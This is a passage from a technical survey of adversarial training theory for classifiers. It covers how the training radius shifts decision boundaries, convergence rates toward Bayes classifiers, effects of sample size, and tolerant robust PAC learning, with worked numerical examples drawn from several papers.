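p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε).

At ε = 0 this gives the Bayes boundary. In higher dimensions the boundary's curvature also matters, because moving a curved boundary towards the inside of the curve shortens it.

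For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the unit square and the probability of label 1 is 0.9 at the centre and falls by 2 per unit of distance until it reaches zero. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 on a disc of radius 0.2. Minimising the adversarial risk over discs gives:

| ε | Best disc radius | Distance from the Bayes boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1987 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.186 | 0.014 |
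| 0.02 | 0.168 | 0.032 |

For small ε, the boundary moves by about 1.25ε. When ε exceeds about 0.029, predicting 0 everywhere is better, just as erasing a small island was better in the previous section.

García Trillos and Murray prove that following the boundary in this way gives the best classifier for small ε in one dimension, and also in higher dimensions if the moving boundary stays smooth. They also show that, to first order in ε, the boundary moves as it would under an explicit penalty on its length. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (2024) repeats the procedure in many small steps, so the adversary can react to each new classifier. The boundary then follows a weighted mean curvature flow, in which more sharply curved parts move faster.

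### Which Bayes classifier the limit selects

Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that the nonlocal perimeter converges to a weighted length as ε tends to zero. The weight is the input density if p₀ and p₁ are continuous. If p₀ and p₁ both jump at the boundary, the weight can also depend on which way the boundary faces.

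This limit matters most when the Bayes classifier is not unique. If both labels are equally likely throughout some region, moving the boundary within that region does not change the clean error. Bungert and Stinson show that, as ε shrinks to zero, every sequence of adversarial solutions has a subsequence that approaches a Bayes classifier with the shortest weighted boundary. Their proof requires that classifier to satisfy a regularity condition, which holds if its boundary is smooth enough and the densities are continuous.

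One of the paper's examples shows why the condition is needed. Inputs lie between −2 and 2, and every threshold from −1 to 1 has the same clean error. The limiting perimeter is smallest at −1, where both densities jump. It is 3/16 there and 4/16 at thresholds inside the range. But attaining the lower value requires moving the threshold past −1 by ε, which adds 3ε/16 to the clean error. Calculating the adversarial risk directly gives a penalty of 5ε/16 at −1 and 4ε/16 at any threshold between −1 + ε and 1 − ε. Adversarial training therefore does not select −1, and the theorem does not apply here because the condition fails.

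Convergence here means that the volume of the region where the two classifiers disagree tends to zero. A thin spike of one label could still extend far into the other label's region.

### How far the boundary can move

Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, ruled out such spikes by bounding the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point of one region to the other region. They showed that this distance tends to zero with ε, within any bounded part of the input space, and that it is at most of order

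ε^(1/(d+2)).

The dimension d enters because their proof bounds a volume. Suppose A contains a point at distance R from the Bayes region. The inputs within ε of A then fill a volume of at least order ε^d near that point. The proof also derives an upper bound on this volume by removing balls of different sizes from A and comparing the risks. Each of d successive rounds tightens the upper bound by a factor of order ε/R². After the last round, it falls below ε^d, contradicting the lower bound, unless ε is at least of order R^(d+2).

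At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this bound is 0.40 in three dimensions and 0.68 in ten. Morris and Murray did not expect it to be the best possible and thought the true rate was ε.

Morris and colleagues later largely confirmed this with the bounds mentioned in the first section, which are of order √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz (so it can have corners) and of order ε if its direction changes gradually. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.01 in any dimension, although the constant in the smooth case typically grows in proportion to d. To guarantee a distance of 0.1 in ten dimensions, the earlier bound required ε = 10⁻¹², while the new ones require only 0.01 and 0.1, respectively.

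The theorem assumes that p₀ and p₁ are continuous everywhere and Lipschitz near the Bayes boundary, and that the input density is positive. The difference between p₀ and p₁ must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so the label probability cannot flatten out as it crosses ½. The two classifiers still disagree only within order √ε of the Bayes boundary when no assumption is made about its shape.

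### Removing a ball

The proof is by contradiction. If the trained region A reached too far outside the Bayes region, cutting a ball out of A would lower the adversarial risk. But A already has the lowest possible adversarial risk, so it cannot reach that far.

Let x* be the point of A farthest from the Bayes region, at distance D, and suppose that A contains the ball of radius ε around x*. (Parts of A too thin to contain such a ball add at most 2ε to the distance.) We then remove from A everything within r + ε of x*.

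- **Gain:** 0s within r of x* that the attacker could exploit are now safe, because the nearest point of A is at least ε away.
- **Loss:** some 1s that were safe inside A are now wrong or open to attack, but only if they lie within r + 2ε of x*.

To compare the two, shrink the larger ball onto the smaller one. Every place with a loss then lands on a place with a gain, and the shrinking multiplies the density of 1s by

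((r + 2ε)/r)^d,

which is about 1 + 2dε/r for small ε. Removing the ball therefore lowers the risk if p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than this factor throughout the ball.

If the boundary may have corners, the ball must be small enough to stay in the region where 0s are more likely, so the proof uses r = D/2. The advantage of the 0s is then of order D, and the extra factor is of order ε/D. The advantage exceeds the extra factor once D is larger than a constant multiple of √ε, so D can be at most of order √ε.

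If the boundary bends gradually, there is room for a ball whose size does not depend on D. The proof centres this ball farther out, so that it only just overlaps the set of inputs within ε of A. The extra factor and the limit on D are then both of order ε.

For example, suppose d = 2 and ε = 0.001, with p₀ = ½ + 2t and p₁ = ½ − 2t at distance t outside the Bayes region. Then A cannot reach out to D = 0.02, because removing a ball of radius 0.1 would lower the risk. The factor for that ball is 1.04, and p₀/p₁ is at least 1.17 inside it. A ball of radius 0.01 placed closer to the Bayes region would not show this, because its factor is 1.44 and p₀/p₁ is at most 1.27 inside it.

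Whether a boundary counts as smooth depends on the attack. An ℓ∞ adversary moves inputs within a cube, so the proof removes a cube. A Bayes region that is an axis-aligned cube therefore counts as smooth, despite its corners.

### Why corners cost more

Morris and colleagues use simplified examples to argue that neither rate can be improved. For the smooth case they use a disc, which shrinks by order ε as in the table above. For the rough case they take a right-angled corner and replace its tip with an arc of radius s. This shortens the boundary by about 0.43s, a reduction of 0.43εs in the error. The arc also mislabels an area of order s² where the advantage of the correct label is of order s, so the clean error rises by order s³. The reduction and the rise balance when s is of order √ε.

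Suppose the advantage equals the distance from the boundary and the input density there is 1. The tip then retreats by about 1.1√ε, which is 0.11 at ε = 0.01 and 0.011 at ε = 0.0001. The calculation considers only circular arcs and replaces the adversarial penalty with ordinary length, so it supports the √ε rate but doesn't prove that this rate is the best possible.

### Memorising the labels

With unlimited data, a smaller radius always gives a better bound, but with n examples, too small a radius lets the classifier fit the noise. The perimeter identity also holds on the training set, but there the penalty depends on how many examples are near the boundary instead of on the boundary's length. So a boundary that runs through the gaps between examples incurs no penalty, however long it is.

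Suppose a million inputs are spread at random over the three-dimensional unit cube, and each has label 1 with probability 0.8. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 everywhere and is wrong on 20% of the training examples. The spacing between examples, n^(−1/d), is 0.01. Take ε = 0.001, the value the 1/√n rule for linear models would give.

As in the first section, a flexible classifier can predict each example's own label throughout the ball of radius ε around it. Two examples conflict only if they have different labels and lie within 0.002 of each other. On average, an example has 0.034 neighbours of either label that close. If the classifier gets one example in each conflicting pair wrong, its adversarial training error is about 0.5%, well below the Bayes classifier's. But it predicts 0 in about 200,000 small balls scattered throughout the cube.

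If ε is less than half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, the classifier can memorise every label with no adversarial training error. Here, that requires ε below about 0.00006. At ε = 0.01, an average example has about 34 neighbours within 2ε, most of them with label 1, so memorising a stray 0 causes adversarial errors on many 1s.

### How large the radius must be

To rule out memorisation, Morris and colleagues require ε to be large compared with a sampling distance, written ηₙ here to distinguish it from the label probability η(x):

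- ηₙ = (log n)^(3/4)/n^(1/2) for d = 2,
- ηₙ = (log n/n)^(1/d) for d > 2.

With high probability, you can turn the true distribution of each label into the sampled one without moving any probability farther than a constant times ηₙ. This bounds the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. It also means that every point of the domain has examples of both labels within a constant times ηₙ.

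The finite-sample theorem assumes that the inputs fill a bounded domain where both labels have densities above a positive constant. Its classifier labels only the training inputs, and the attack moves one training input onto another. With high probability, for constants c and C that do not depend on n or ε:

- **Lipschitz boundary:** if ηₙ < c·ε^(3/2), the distance between the trained and Bayes regions is at most C√ε.
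- **Smoother boundary:** if ηₙ < c·ε^(2+κ) for some fixed κ > 0, the distance is at most Cε.

The exponents come from repeating the ball argument with sampled data. Estimates of how many examples a region contains can be wrong, mainly because of examples within ηₙ of its surface. For a region made of balls of radius ε, the fraction of its volume that lies this close to the surface is at most of order ηₙ/ε. (ChatGPT supplied the first proof of this inequality, which the researchers used to extend the theorem to attacks such as ℓ∞.) The advantage of the correct label must outweigh this sampling error. At a distance of √ε from the boundary, the advantage is of order √ε, so ηₙ/ε must be below order √ε. At a distance of ε, ηₙ/ε must be below order ε, so ηₙ must be below order ε². The small extra power κ allows for the possibility that the ball's overlap with the inputs near A grows quickly as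 the ball widens.

Both conditions set a minimum radius. Solving them and substituting into the error bounds gives, with constants and κ ignored:

| Bayes boundary | Smallest permitted ε | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | ηₙ^(2/3) | ηₙ^(1/3) |
| Smoother | ηₙ^(1/2) | ηₙ^(1/2) |

For d = 3 and n = 1,000,000, ηₙ is about 0.024. With a rough boundary, ε must be at least 0.083, and at that radius the bound on the distance is 0.29. With a smooth boundary, the smallest ε and the bound are both 0.155. The rough-case theorem also applies to smooth boundaries, so in the smooth case, raising ε from 0.083 to 0.155 lowers the bound from 0.29 to 0.155.

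These radii shrink slowly. In three dimensions, halving the guaranteed distance takes about 64 times as much data in the smooth case and 512 times as much in the rough case, ignoring logarithms. As n grows, a radius proportional to 1/√n falls below the permitted range in every dimension the theorem covers.

The constants also matter. One step of the proof requires ηₙ to be below ε/(8d). In three dimensions with a million examples, this alone requires a radius ε above 0.58, more than half the width of a unit cube. The theorem therefore gives a rate at which ε can shrink, but no usable value at this sample size.

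A bound on the boundary's position also limits the clean error. Moving a smooth boundary by D mislabels a strip of width D where the correct label's advantage is at most of order D, so the excess error is of order D². At the smallest permitted radius in the smooth case, this excess error is of order ηₙ, or 0.024 in the example. The minimax rate for clean classification with β = α = 1 is 0.004.

### The radius the researchers hope for

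Morris and colleagues hope, but have not proved, that in the smooth case ε need only exceed a multiple of ηₙ. They reason that the data must resolve a layer of width ε along the boundary, which requires examples in every ball of radius ε. They attribute the extra factor of ε in their condition to the technical difficulty of controlling the difference between the sample and the true distribution. If they are right, a radius of about 0.024 would be enough in the example, and the classifier's boundary would be within about 0.024 of the Bayes boundary. They make no such conjecture for rough boundaries.

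Some support comes from Bungert and Stinson, who prove that the perimeter penalty on randomly sampled points converges to the same weighted length as before if ε tends to zero but ε/ηₙ tends to infinity. Their result covers only the penalty, with the labels divided in their true proportions, and not a classifier fitted to noisy labels.

A rough calculation suggests that label noise requires a larger radius in low dimensions. For d = 3, pushing a patch of the boundary √ε wide outwards by ε changes the prediction in a volume of order ε². This raises the clean error by order ε³, because the label advantage there is of order ε, and the extra boundary area adds another term of order ε³ to the adversarial error. But chance variation in the labels of the roughly nε² training examples in that volume can lower the training error by about √(nε²)/n = ε/√n. This chance reduction exceeds the true increase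 in error when ε is below n^(−1/4), which is 0.032 for a million examples.

That is close to ηₙ at this sample size, but ηₙ shrinks at nearly n^(−1/3), so the gap widens as n grows. In d dimensions, the same calculation gives a minimum radius of order n^(−2/(d+5)). In four or fewer dimensions, this minimum shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d), so a radius of order ηₙ would be too small to keep the boundary within order ε. The proved condition takes ε of order ηₙ^(1/2), which is large enough to avoid this problem in every dimension from two upwards.

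## Training at a radius different from the attack's

A radius meant for clean prediction can shrink as the sample grows, but a defender usually sets the training radius ε equal to the attack radius r, whatever the sample size. There are several reasons to choose a different value. Scarce data can favour a training radius below r, but one family of guarantees needs a radius slightly above it.

### Adversarial training with few examples

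Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that adversarial training can raise adversarial risk when there are few training examples. In their model the label y is +1 or −1. The first of the d input coordinates is a signal equal to s·y, and the other d − 1 are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the signal, by up to r < s, so the signal's sign still matches the label after an attack.

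They study the max-margin linear classifier, which keeps the worst perturbed training example as far as possible on the correct side of the boundary. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to it. When n < d − 1, the noise coordinates can separate the training examples by themselves, with a margin of about σ√(d/n). Perturbing the training inputs cuts the signal's margin from s to s − ε and leaves the noise margin alone. The classifier weights signal and noise in proportion to these two margins, so a larger ε shifts weight onto the noise. Its adversarial error is about

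Φ(−(s − ε)(s − r) / (σ²√(d/n))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This increases with ε at every attack radius below s, including r = 0, so the theorem covers clean risk too. For d = 1,000, s = 6, r = 4 and σ = 1, the formula gives these adversarial errors:

| n | ε = 0 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 13% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 3.7% | 19% |
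| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |

Training at ε = r does the most damage here at around 20 examples. With fewer, standard training also does badly. The largest radius that keeps the adversarial error below 5% grows with the sample size, from about 0.2 at n = 20 to 2.3 at n = 50 and 3.4 at n = 100.

That is the opposite of the rule for clean prediction, where a larger radius suppresses noise in small samples. Here the perturbation weakens only the useful coordinate and cannot alter the noise coordinates. It does the most harm when the sample is too small to show that the noise coordinates are useless.

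Clarysse and colleagues attribute the harm to clean error, which they say rises by more than the drop in susceptibility, the share of inputs whose prediction an attack can change. But by their formulas, increasing ε from 0 to 4 at n = 50 in this example raises clean error only to 0.4% and susceptibility from 0.4% to 19%. Susceptibility starts to fall only when ε passes about 5.

The result depends heavily on the attack's direction. A Euclidean adversary with the same radius would subtract ε from the margin of every classifier with unit-length weights, so the best direction would not change. Clarysse and colleagues call attacks that concentrate on the signal "directed". They extend the theorem to ℓ1 attacks, because an ℓ1 adversary puts its whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest weight, which in their setting is the signal. The theorem covers only n < d − 1, where standard training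 always outperforms training at a positive radius. Only the experiments show adversarial training overtaking standard training.

### Masks, blur and bad lighting

Those experiments use attacks that hide part of the object. On CIFAR-10, the attacker blacks out a 2 × 2 square of pixels. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto unrelated landscapes, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. There the attacker either blurs the bird as if it were moving or changes its brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

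In all three cases, adversarial training gave a higher adversarial error than standard training in small samples and a lower one in large samples. Under the lighting attack, it did worse below about 200 images. Under motion blur, it did worse with 20 images but better with 50. It also did worse in small samples on a hand-gesture dataset.

Early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data is lowest, reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. With 20 Waterbirds images and ε = r = 0.3, the average adversarial error under the lighting attack was 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for standard training.

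A weaker training attack also helped when samples were small. Searching every position for the worst mask is slow, so Clarysse and colleagues searched only a shortlist of promising positions during training. With few samples, a longer shortlist raised the adversarial error, even though it brought the search closer to the true worst case. Elsewhere in the field, weak training attacks are usually thought to leave models vulnerable to strong ones.

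These 2022 experiments used residual networks. At each sample size, the CIFAR-10 runs all used the same random subset of images, so their error bars reflect the randomness of training but not the choice of images. The samples were also very small for image classification, although the Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

### When more data lowers clean accuracy

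Suppose you keep ε fixed and collect more data, and you care about clean risk. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2021), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, describe three regimes for a linear classifier:

- **Weak:** ε is well below the signal strength, and more data always lowers the clean loss.
- **Medium:** ε is just below the signal strength, and the clean loss falls, rises and then falls again.
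- **Strong:** ε is at least the signal strength, and beyond some sample size more data always raises the clean loss.

Their model is simple enough to work out by hand. Take a single feature equal to μ·y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a weight w between −1 and 1, and the linear loss −y·w·x. Let m be the training average of yᵢxᵢ. Training then maximises

w·m − ε|w|,

so w is 1 if m > ε, −1 if m < −ε, and 0 in between. The clean loss is −μ times the average weight.

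As n grows, m approaches μ. If ε exceeds μ, the weight therefore approaches 0, and the classifier ignores its input. A small sample sometimes has m > ε by chance, which gives the right weight, but this becomes rarer with more data. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, the average weight is 0.30 at n = 4, 0.16 at n = 16 and 0.006 at n = 100.

The same calculation does not produce the medium regime. For ε below μ, each extra example makes m > ε more likely and m < −ε less likely, so the clean loss only falls. At ε = 0.9, the average weight is 0.51, 0.58 and 0.69 for the same three sample sizes. The reported pattern appears if w is set to −1 instead of 0 when m is between 0 and ε, and to 1 instead of 0 when m is between −ε and 0. The averages are then 0.34, 0.20 and 0.38. But that choice of w does not minimise the training loss, so the theorem seems to rest on a mistake.

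A simulation with a loss that counts errors gives better support for a medium regime. It used a threshold classifier on one feature, with μ = σ = 1. For radii between 0.7 and 1.0, the clean error first rose and then fell as n increased.

Min and colleagues also prove a version for a loss that counts errors, in a grid they call the Manhattan model. Each of N columns holds one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The boundary is a step function, and ties go to the function closest to zero. If ε > 2μ, seeing a positive point pushes the boundary in its column down past the negative point. The classifier then gets that negative point wrong. Each column seen in training therefore costs half its probability, and the clean error is

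½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 100 columns, this is 5% after 10 examples and 32% after 100. The example is contrived, because the tie-breaking rule gives a perfect boundary even with no data. For ε < 2μ, the error is zero at every n.

Simulations with other losses also gave weak and strong regimes. A support vector machine with two features, each with a signal of 1, switched from the weak to the strong regime between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7. In one-feature linear regression, the switch came between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard normal inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. Min and colleagues suggest that the Poisson inputs are more robust because distinct values are at least 1 apart. A simpler explanation is that the Poisson inputs are much larger. With a true slope of 1 and noise of variance 1, the condition for a zero fit in linear regression gives a radius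 of 0.89 for the normal inputs and 6.8 for the Poisson ones.

The strong regime is therefore mostly a reason to avoid a radius comparable to the signal. A smaller ε at every n fixes the problem, rather than a schedule that varies ε with n.

### Where adversarial training stops resembling standard training

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, look for the radius at which the two kinds of training part ways. For linear regression with independent normal inputs and a Euclidean adversary, the threshold is of order

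√(d/n).

Well below the threshold, the adversarial and ordinary weights stay close throughout gradient descent, and their difference is negligible next to the standard error of the ordinary fit. Well above it, the two fits differ noticeably. If d grows in proportion to n, the adversarial weights shrink to zero.

The threshold is the radius at which the bias from a Euclidean adversary, about 0.8εσ in total, becomes comparable to the sampling error, about σ√(d/n). With ten inputs (d = 10), the threshold is about 0.12 for n = 1,000 and 0.012 for n = 100,000. For fixed d, it again shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

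For neural networks, Xing and colleagues compare losses, because the weights of two networks can't be compared this way. Their threshold is the largest ε at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than the clean test loss of a normally trained network. For a residual network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the clean test loss was 0.184 with normal training. The adversarial training loss was 0.180 at ε = 0.5/255 and 0.215 at ε = 1/255, so the threshold is about 0.5/255.

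| Dataset | n | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.5/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 4.0/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.0/255 |

The threshold falls as n grows, as the theory predicts, but much faster. On CIFAR-10, with five times as much data, it fell by a factor of 6.6 instead of the predicted 2.2. On CIFAR-100, with twice as much data, it fell by a factor of 4 instead of 1.4. Part of the fall follows from the threshold's definition, since the gap between training and test loss narrows with more data. Xing and colleagues add that a network needs more capacity to fit more attacked images, and on MNIST a wider layer raised the threshold from 26/255 to 48/255.

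They also varied ε and n together, training on 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at six radii from 1/255 to 16/255. They trained with a fast one-step attack, a method that can fail abruptly and leave the network with almost no accuracy against a stronger attack. This failure began at 12/255 with 10,000 images and at 8/255 with 50,000.

Xing and colleagues call the threshold a diagnosis, not a rule for choosing the radius. It does not measure adversarial risk at a given r, and the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is 16 times the threshold. They also warn against concluding that more data hurts. Above the threshold, adversarial training differs from standard training, but with enough data it still converges to the best solution for its own objective.

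### Vision transformers

The experiments so far used convolutional networks or simpler models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses learned weights, called attention, to set how much each patch counts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified two-layer model. Each training image has one patch containing a signal of length s, which points in one of two perpendicular directions depending on the label. The other patches contain only noise. In both training and testing, the adversary can move every patch by up to ε.

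They find three regimes. Write k for the width of the attention layer.

- **ε up to order s/log k:** attention learns to pick out the signal patch, much as in standard training.
- **ε from there up to order s:** the perturbation cancels the updates to attention, which stays nearly uniform. The transformer behaves like a linear model and needs more data or a stronger signal.
- **ε of at least s:** every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25%.

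In the lower two regimes the network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still have low clean and adversarial risk. The adversarial error is at most

exp(−C·(s/σ)²·(1 − ε/s)²)

for some constant C, where σ is the noise level in each coordinate. The clean bound is the same without the last factor.

The problem is worse than the 25% result suggests. The two signals are √2·s apart, so an attacker with radius 0.71s can move either one to the midpoint between them. No classifier can then tell the labels apart, so the adversarial error is at least 50%.

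The regime boundaries don't contain n explicitly, but they depend on it indirectly because the theorem requires the width k to grow at least as fast as n², up to logarithms. If k also grows no faster than some power of n, the limit s/log k shrinks roughly as 1/log n, which is far slower than 1/√n.

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues fixed the radius ε and varied the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio. On synthetic data they used 2 to 22 examples and a radius of 0.05s. On real images they used 1,000 to 6,000 examples for MNIST, 1,000 to 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100 to 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. Clean and adversarial accuracy both rose with the sample size and the signal-to-noise ratio. The pattern was the same for a standard-size transformer when they trained only its last attention layer.

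In a separate experiment, they varied the radius with n fixed at 25. At 0.02s, attention settled on the signal patch. At 0.1s, the training loss still went to zero but attention stayed nearly uniform, and at 0.5s the loss did not fall. They connect that failure to the theorem, but the theorem only covers radii of at least s. These runs track training progress, not test accuracy, and because the study never varies n and ε together, it can't show whether the best radius depends on the sample size.

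### Training slightly beyond the attack

Tolerant learning instead sets the training radius above r. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023) note that people rarely know the exact size of the attack, so they ask for a classifier whose adversarial risk at radius r is at most *a* above the lowest risk that any classifier in a given class achieves at radius (1 + γ)r. The tolerance γ might be 0.1.

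Without tolerance, the best known guarantees for arbitrary classes can require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The algorithms behind them are also complicated. The 2023 paper shows that a simple method works once there is some tolerance:

1. Replace each training input with a random point within (1 + γ)r of it.
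2. Train an ordinary classifier on these points.
3. At test time, predict the majority label that this classifier gives within γr of the input.

The smoothing step labels each input by a majority vote of the ordinary classifier's labels over a small ball of radius γr around it. Suppose the vote is wrong at an attacked input z within r of the original input x. Then the ordinary classifier mislabels at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a fraction (1 + 1/γ)^(−d) of it. So if the ordinary classifier mislabels less than half that fraction of the large ball, no attack within r of x succeeds.

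The fraction is tiny in high dimension, and the ordinary classifier must be accurate enough to match it. Ignoring constants and the dependence on the failure probability, the number of examples needed is

v·(1 + 1/γ)^d / a.

This assumes that some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk at radius (1 + γ)r. The same paper reduces the requirement to order v·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/a, up to logarithms, by combining many classifiers and encoding them in a small part of the training set. The table compares the two γ-dependent factors for d = 10.

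| γ | (1 + 1/γ)^d | d·log(1 + 1/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 59,049 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 24 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 46 |

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, get nearly the smaller bound from a much simpler method. They run adversarial training at radius (1 + γ)r and then take the majority vote over radius γr. The number of examples is of order

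v·(log v + d·log(1 + 1/γ)) / a.

The proof places a finite set of points in each large ball so that every mislabelled region large enough to change a vote contains at least one of them. This takes about v·(1 + 1/γ)^d points, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number, so d enters as a factor rather than an exponent. The algorithm does not have to construct the points, because only the proof uses them.

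If no classifier in the class has zero risk, a variant gives a similar bound with a² in place of a. The variant lays a grid over the input space, trains against the grid points within (1 + γ)r of each example, and gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. In ten dimensions with γ = 0.1, each ball contains trillions of grid points, so training is infeasible even when the sample requirement is modest.

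These bounds also give the smallest tolerance that a given sample supports. With v = 11, d = 10 and a = 0.1, and again ignoring constants, the 2023 bound, v·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/a, requires about 2,600 examples for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 5,100 for a tolerance of 0.01. As the sample grows, the training radius approaches r from above very quickly. For an attack of size 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the training radius from 0.11 to 0.101.

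A larger γ weakens the guarantee, because the comparison is with the best adversarial risk at a larger radius, (1 + γ)r. If inputs are uniform on the unit interval and the label changes at ½, the best threshold has an adversarial risk of 0.20 at radius 0.1 and 0.22 at radius 0.11. The guarantee with r = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 therefore allows a risk of 0.22 + a. None of these theorems shows that training at (1 + γ)r gives a lower adversarial risk than training at r.

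Tolerance removes the need for perfect precision. Ashtiani and colleagues consider one positive example at −1, one negative example at 1, and an attack radius of just under 1. Only a threshold at exactly 0 is safe, and random perturbations almost never put it there. Any other threshold has an adversarial risk of ½. At a slightly larger radius, the balls around the two examples overlap and even the best threshold has a risk of ½. The tolerant guarantee compares the learner's risk with this larger-radius risk, so a threshold that misses 0 can still meet it.

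The smoothing step is unnecessary for regular classes, in which every input lies in some ball that has a single label. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that a tolerant form of adversarial training is enough for these classes. Its bound is of order v·d/a², up to a logarithm that includes 1/γ, where γ is now a distance and not a fraction of r. The paper also points out that for linear classifiers and attacks within a fixed Euclidean ball, adversarial training at r itself succeeds with about d/a² examples, so tolerance gives no advantage there. However, the 2025 paper proves that for some classes with v = 1, every method whose output stays inside the class fails, whatever the tolerance.

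These guarantees are consistent with the harm that Clarysse and colleagues found. Their theorem assumes fewer than d examples, and linear classifiers through the origin have v = d, so every bound above is larger than that. With so few examples, tolerant learning gives no guarantee for training at a radius above r, and in their model a radius below r works better.
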